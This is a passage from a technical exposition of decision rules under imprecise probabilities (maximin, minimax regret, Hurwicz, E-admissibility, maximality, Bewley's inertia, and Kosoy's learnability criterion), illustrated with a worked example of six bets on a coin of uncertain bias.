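| 3 | (3, 2) | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.70 | 2.49 | 0.60 |
| 4 | (0.5, 3) | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.78 | 1.55 |
| 5 | (2.35, 2.35) | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
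| 6 | (4.1, −0.3) | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.86 | 1.95 |

The maximin rule picks bet 5, which has the highest lower expectation. The maximax rule ranks bets by their best case instead and picks bet 2. The Hurwicz rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, ranks acts by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected utilities. With equal weights, it picks bet 3. On this coin, the equal-weight rule is the same as maximising expected utility with p = 0.49, the middle of the interval, because each bet's lowest and highest expected utilities are at the interval's two ends.

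A bet's regret under a prior is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best bet available under that prior. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* defines minimax regret for a set of priors as choosing the bet whose largest regret over the set is smallest. At p = 0.28, bet 3 is 0.6 worse than bet 2, while bet 5 is only 0.53 worse. At p = 0.7, bet 5 is 0.45 worse than bet 1, so the rule picks bet 5.

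That choice depends on bet 2, which the agent doesn't take. If bet 2 is withdrawn, bet 3's largest regret falls to 0.1 while bet 5's stays at 0.45, so the agent switches to bet 3. Under maximin, withdrawing a bet the agent doesn't take never changes its choice, because an act's lower expectation doesn't depend on which other acts are available.

Minimax regret does better in another of Bradley's examples. A coin has a completely unknown bias, and the agent can bet £1 on heads on the next toss or £1 on ten heads in a row. Both bets have a lowest expected value of 0 and a highest of 1. Any rule that uses only those two numbers ranks the bets equally, although the single toss is better for every bias except 0 and 1. If a penny is added to both payoffs of the ten-toss bet, maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule all favour it, while minimax regret still favours the single toss because its maximum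 regret is lower.

### Rules that can keep several bets

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility, which keeps every act that is best under at least one prior in C. Bet 2 is best up to p = 0.4, bet 3 from there to 2/3, and bet 1 above that, so the rule keeps bets 1, 2 and 3. Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, discards an act only if a single rival has higher expected utility under every prior in C. Throughout the interval, bet 5 beats bet 4 and bet 1 beats bet 6. No other bet loses to a single rival throughout, so maximality keeps bets 1, 2, 3 and 5.

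An even more permissive rule, interval dominance, discards an act only if its highest expected utility is below some rival's lowest. Here it removes only bet 4. Troffaes suggests using it as a quick first filter, since it needs only two numbers for each act and never removes an act the stricter rules would keep.

Maximin and E-admissibility conflict here. Maximin picks bet 5, but bet 2 is better than bet 5 whenever p is below 0.4125, and bet 3 is better whenever p is above 0.35. These ranges overlap and cover the whole interval, so bet 5 is not best under any prior, although no single bet beats it under every prior.

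### What a trustworthy coin changes

Suppose the agent can randomise, and takes bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5. This mixture is the act (2.4, 2.4), which beats bet 5 however the coin lands. It is also a best act under p = 0.4, because bets 2 and 3 are then both worth 2.4 and no bet is worth more.

| Rule | From the six bets | With all their mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 5 | 20% bet 2, 80% bet 3 |
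| Minimax regret | 5 | about 24% bet 2, 76% bet 3 |
| Maximax | 2 | 2 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 3 | 3 |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 | every mixture of 2 and 3, and every mixture of 3 and 1 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 | the same as E-admissibility |

Maximin and E-admissibility don't conflict when the menu is compact and convex. By the minimax theorem, a maximin act is then best under a least favourable prior, and that prior belongs to C, so the act is E-admissible. Without mixtures there may be no such prior. Under every prior, at least one of the six bets is worth 2.4 or more, but no single bet guarantees more than 2.35. Even with mixtures, the two rules still differ, because E-admissibility keeps many acts that maximin rejects.

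On a compact convex menu, E-admissibility and maximality allow the same acts, as Walley proved. Suppose an act f is not best under any prior in C, so E-admissibility discards it. Then for every p in C, some act g in the menu makes p·(g − f) positive, so the smallest value of p·(g − f) that Murphy can force by choosing p first is also positive. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same when the agent chooses g first. So a single act g is better than f under every prior in C, and maximality discards f too.

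This proof needs C to be closed. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a three-state example in which C is not closed, because C is a triangle of distributions without one corner and part of an edge next to it. The agent can choose (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (1, 0, 0), g = (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2) or any mixture of them. The act g is best only under distributions on the missing part of the edge, including its endpoint (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), where all three acts have expected utility 0.2. So g is not E-admissible, but it is maximal because no mixture of the other two acts beats it under every distribution in C.

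Adding that endpoint to C makes g E-admissible but doesn't change the answer under maximin or maximality. The endpoint is then an extreme point of C that is not exposed, like the corner of the curved menu. Schervish and colleagues conclude that, of these three rules, only E-admissibility can distinguish the two sets.

### When filling in the set matters

Replacing a set of priors with its convex hull changes nothing for maximin, but it can change which bets E-admissibility allows. Suppose the agent knows that the coin came from one of two machines, one that makes coins with p = 0.28 and one that makes coins with p = 0.7. Only bets 2 and 1 are best under at least one of these priors, so E-admissibility rejects bet 3. The convex hull adds every value between 0.28 and 0.7, and E-admissibility then allows bet 3.

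Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, object that filling in a set like this can make an agent needlessly indecisive. Their objection isn't persuasive for these bets, since bet 3 guarantees 2.28 and the other two guarantee at most 1.2. It is stronger when the agent knows that events are independent.

In their example, someone tosses a coin twice, independently, and the probability p of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. Averaging the distributions for the two extreme coins gives two heads a probability of 0.13, and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.17. No single coin gives independent tosses these probabilities. An agent using the average would pay $13 for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads, and would accept $25.50 to pay out $150 on heads followed by tails. Together, these deals have a negative expected value for every p strictly between 0.1 and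 0.5, and lose $10 on average at p = 0.3. A maximin agent would refuse the pair, even after filling in the set, because the pair's lower expectation is that $10 loss.

### The case for leaving the choice open

Knowing that p is between 0.28 and 0.7 is enough to reject bets 4 and 6, but not to rank bets 1, 2 and 3, since each is best for some values of p in that range. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule get a single answer by adding a degree of pessimism, which nothing about the coin supports. The strongest reason for letting a rule return several acts is that the agent can then separate what its evidence rules out from what it has to decide on other grounds.

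Troffaes points out that under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, shrinking C can remove acts from the set the rule returns but can never add any. For example, if the agent learns that p is between 0.45 and 0.6, E-admissibility leaves only bet 3. Maximin, however, can switch to an act it had rejected. If the lower end of the interval rises from 0.28 to 0.36, it drops bet 5 and picks bet 3.

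This position gives up completeness, one of the VNM axioms. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) removed completeness from the Anscombe–Aumann version of expected utility. Bewley had circulated the paper in 1986, the year of Gilboa and Schmeidler's early version. Such an agent finds f at least as good as g only if f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in C. Like Siniscalchi's car maker, it can't rank bets 2 and 3 but isn't indifferent between them, since adding 0.01 to both payoffs of bet 2 still leaves them unranked.

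An agent that gives up completeness can keep independence. Between bets 3 and 5, a maximin agent picks bet 5. Suppose each is blended half and half with bet 2. The bet 3 blend has payoffs (1.5, 3) and a worst-case expected utility of 1.95, while the bet 5 blend has payoffs (1.175, 3.175) and a worst-case expected utility of 1.775, so the agent's preference reverses. E-admissibility keeps both options before and after blending. Under any one prior, blending halves both expected utilities and then adds the same amount to each, so each option remains best under the same priors as before.

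Seidenfeld's *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* (1988) compares the two departures from expected utility named in its title and favours keeping independence. The main argument concerns decisions made in stages. Bradley reports that in such decisions agents that violate independence pay to avoid free information, as a maximin agent that expected to abandon its plan did with Ellsberg's urn. E-admissibility doesn't force an agent to abandon its plan. If a plan is best under some prior in C, the rest of the plan is still best under that prior after a Bayesian update, as long as the prior gave the news positive probability. The planned act therefore remains permissible, but the rule doesn't require the agent to choose it, since other acts may be permissible too.

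### The agent still has to act

The obvious objection is that an agent has to output one action, so a rule that only narrows the choice to bets 1, 2 and 3 is incomplete.

Bewley's answer is an inertia assumption, under which the agent leaves its status quo only for something it prefers. This produces an action, but the action depends on where the agent starts. An agent that holds bet 4 moves to bet 5, the only bet that beats it under every prior. An agent that holds bet 6 moves to bet 1 for the same reason. Neither moves again, so two agents with the same beliefs, utilities and menu end up with different bets.

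Inertia can also make an agent miss a sure gain. Suppose someone offers the agent (−1, 1.5) and then, before the toss, (1.5, −1). Each offer has a positive expected utility for some values of p and a negative one for others, so the agent refuses both. Accepting both would have given it 0.5 for certain. A maximin agent that considered the offers one at a time would also refuse them, since their lower expectations are −0.25 and −0.3. If either agent knows that the second offer is coming, it can avoid this loss by choosing among whole plans, because accepting both offers beats refusing both under every prior.

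Levi replied that the agent should first find the E-admissible acts, then choose among them by a second criterion, such as security. If security means the highest lower expectation, the agent picks bet 3. Bradley credits Seidenfeld with pointing out a flaw in this combination, which the six bets also show. Without bet 2, bet 5 is best for values of p below 0.35, so it becomes E-admissible, and the agent picks it as the most secure bet. Adding bet 2 makes the agent switch from bet 5 to bet 3. Under minimax regret, adding bet 2 makes the agent switch from bet 3 to bet 5.

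A third reply is that the agent may pick any act the rule allows. Bradley thinks this expects too much of the rule, because every rule that narrows the choice beyond maximality has a serious defect. E-admissibility, for example, allows bet 5 when the only alternative is bet 1, bet 2 or bet 3, but rules it out when all three are available. Bradley therefore treats maximality as a necessary condition for a reasonable choice and doubts that a sufficient one exists.

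Bradley's position is the most defensible of these for an agent with other considerations to draw on, such as a person who can ask how much a loss would hurt. It is less useful to someone designing a machine, because the designer must also specify and defend how the machine will choose among the remaining acts.

### Between incompleteness and intransitivity

An agent can also keep completeness and give up transitivity. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied such preferences, which they call justifiable. Under these preferences, f is at least as good as g if some prior in C gives f at least as high an expected utility as g. Any two acts are then comparable, but transitivity can fail. Bet 4 is at least as good as bet 3, because it is worth slightly more at p = 0.28. Bet 3 is at least as good as bet 5, because it is worth more at p = 0.7. Transitivity would require bet 4 to be at least as good as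 bet 5, but bet 5 is better under every prior.

In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) study a family of preferences that includes both Bewley's and these. The agent has a collection of sets of priors, which they interpret as the opinions of several selves. In one comparison, f passes against g if at least one self finds f at least as good as g under all of its priors. In the other, f passes if every self finds f at least as good as g under at least one of its priors.

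All the preferences in the family satisfy continuity and independence. They also have complete preferences among constant acts. Nakamura and Yanagita then ask what two further conditions add:

- Completeness holds exactly when some collection represents the agent as accepting f over g if f passes either comparison.
- A weak form of transitivity holds exactly when some collection represents the agent as requiring f to pass both. The condition is that if a constant act x is at least as good as f, and f is at least as good as a constant act y, then x is at least as good as y.
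- When both conditions hold, the agent averages f's advantage over g in the two comparisons.

If the interval from 0.28 to 0.7 is the only set in the collection, the first rule gives justifiable preferences and the second gives Bewley's. The third averages the smallest and largest advantages of f over g. For bets on one coin, this is again expected utility at p = 0.49, so the agent picks bet 3. With three states, the average can lead to cycles. If the only set contains every distribution, the agent prefers (1, 1, 0) to (−2, 3, 2), (−2, 3, 2) to (0, 0, 4), and (0, 0, 4) to (1, 1, 0). The weak condition doesn't rule out this cycle because it applies only to comparisons that start and end with constant acts.

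Karni and Vierø (2021) define degrees of incompleteness in people's preferences, with separate measures for beliefs and tastes, and design payment schemes that give people a reason to reveal these degrees truthfully.

### Which rules allow an agent to learn

Kosoy has proposed testing rules differently, by whether an agent that follows a rule can learn about its environment. The agent acts and observes repeatedly, and gives later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones. A hypothesis and a policy together determine a credal set over short sequences of actions and observations, taken from a randomly chosen time. A decision rule is any continuous function that assigns a score to such a set. For maximin, the score is the lowest expected reward.

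A class of hypotheses is learnable under a rule if an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can do nearly as well as one that does. More exactly, the agent must have one policy for each discount rate, whichever hypothesis is true, and under each hypothesis the policy's score must approach the best possible score as the agent becomes more patient.

According to Kosoy, an agent using maximin can learn the class of all finite "communicating" environments. Roughly, these are environments with finitely many states where the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Weaker conditions also suffice, such as always being able to force a return to the starting point. An agent can also learn this class using the Hurwicz rule with any weights, and apparently using any rule whose score never falls when the credal set grows, such as maximax. Kosoy finds rules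 of this last kind uninteresting because the agent can assume that its uncertainty will be resolved in its favor.

Rules that add the worst cases of two different rewards fail in general, as a small example shows. Each pull of a safe arm yields 0.4 each of rewards A and B. Under the first hypothesis, a second arm always yields (1, 0), meaning 1 of A and none of B. Under the second hypothesis, Murphy chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on each pull of that arm. The score is the lowest average of A plus the lowest average of B. Always pulling the safe arm scores 0.8 under either hypothesis, while always pulling the second arm scores 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

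To do well under the first hypothesis, the agent must keep pulling the second arm for as long as it yields (1, 0). But under the second hypothesis, Murphy can also make the arm yield (1, 0) forever, which leaves the agent with almost none of B. Murphy could instead make it always yield (0, 1), which limits the average of A to 0.4. The policy therefore scores at most about 0.4 under the second hypothesis, half of what the safe arm would give. More exploration doesn't help, because the worst case for A and the worst case for B occur in different runs, and the agent experiences only one run. If the agent added the rewards before taking the worst case, the problem would disappear, because the second arm would then yield a total of 1 on every pull.

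Kosoy reports that adding a maximin score to a score that never falls as the set grows also fails in general. The Hurwicz rule has this form, but both of its parts use the same reward. In a bandit problem, for example, one policy can do well in both the best case and the worst case by starting with the arm that has the highest best case and switching to the arm with the highest worst case if the rewards disappoint.

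Whether any other continuous rule is learnable is an open problem. Such a rule could lead to a useful generalisation of infra-Bayesianism. If none exists, learnability would be a new kind of argument for maximin, since as far as Kosoy knows no one has used it as an axiom in decision theory. For now, the learnability argument shows only that some alternatives to maximin fail. It also applies only to rules that score each policy, which excludes E-admissibility and maximality.

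### Reducing the Hurwicz rule to maximin

Kosoy has a way to turn the Hurwicz rule into maximin, which matters if that rule is the main competitor left. Let w be the weight on the worst case, let a* be an act that the Hurwicz rule chooses, and let μ be the distribution in C that gives a* its highest expected utility. Kosoy replaces each distribution p in C with the blend wp + (1 − w)μ. Any act that maximin chooses with the new set is one that the Hurwicz rule could have chosen with C.

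An act's lower expectation over the new set is w times its lowest expected utility over C plus (1 − w) times its expected utility under μ. This is never more than its Hurwicz value, which replaces the expected utility under μ with the act's highest expected utility over C. The two are equal for a*. So no act's lower expectation over the new set exceeds that of a*, and any act that ties with a* has at least as high a Hurwicz value.

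For the six bets with w = 1/2, a* is bet 3 and μ is p = 0.7. The new interval runs from 0.49 to 0.7, and over that interval bet 3 has the highest lower expectation, 2.49.

However, the new set depends on the menu. If only bets 1 and 2 were available, the Hurwicz rule would pick bet 2, with a value of 2.04 against 1.96 for bet 1, but maximin with the interval from 0.49 to 0.7 would pick bet 1. For this coin, the single prior p = 0.49 would reproduce the equal-weight rule on every menu, but in general no fixed set can do so, because a maximin agent never values a mixture of two equally good acts below the acts. The equal-weight rule can. Suppose there are three states and C contains every distribution. Equal weights give (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) a value of 1/2 each, but give an even mixture of them only 1/4.

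This limitation matters less for an agent that makes a single choice among complete policies, which is the case Kosoy has in mind. Kosoy gives the agent a simplicity prior, which puts more weight on hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Blending μ into every hypothesis turns one simplicity prior into another, so the two rules are essentially equivalent if the utility function is simple and w isn't too small. If the utility function takes a long description, the new prior is biased in a way that a plain simplicity prior is not. As w shrinks, the sets become narrower, until at w = 0 each contains a single distribution and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

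A commenter suggested that the result really supports Hurwicz-like rules, because it shows that simplicity priors lead to them. Kosoy answered that the result shows that someone who already accepts the Hurwicz rule can use maximin with a different simplicity prior instead, and that this doesn't justify the Hurwicz rule.
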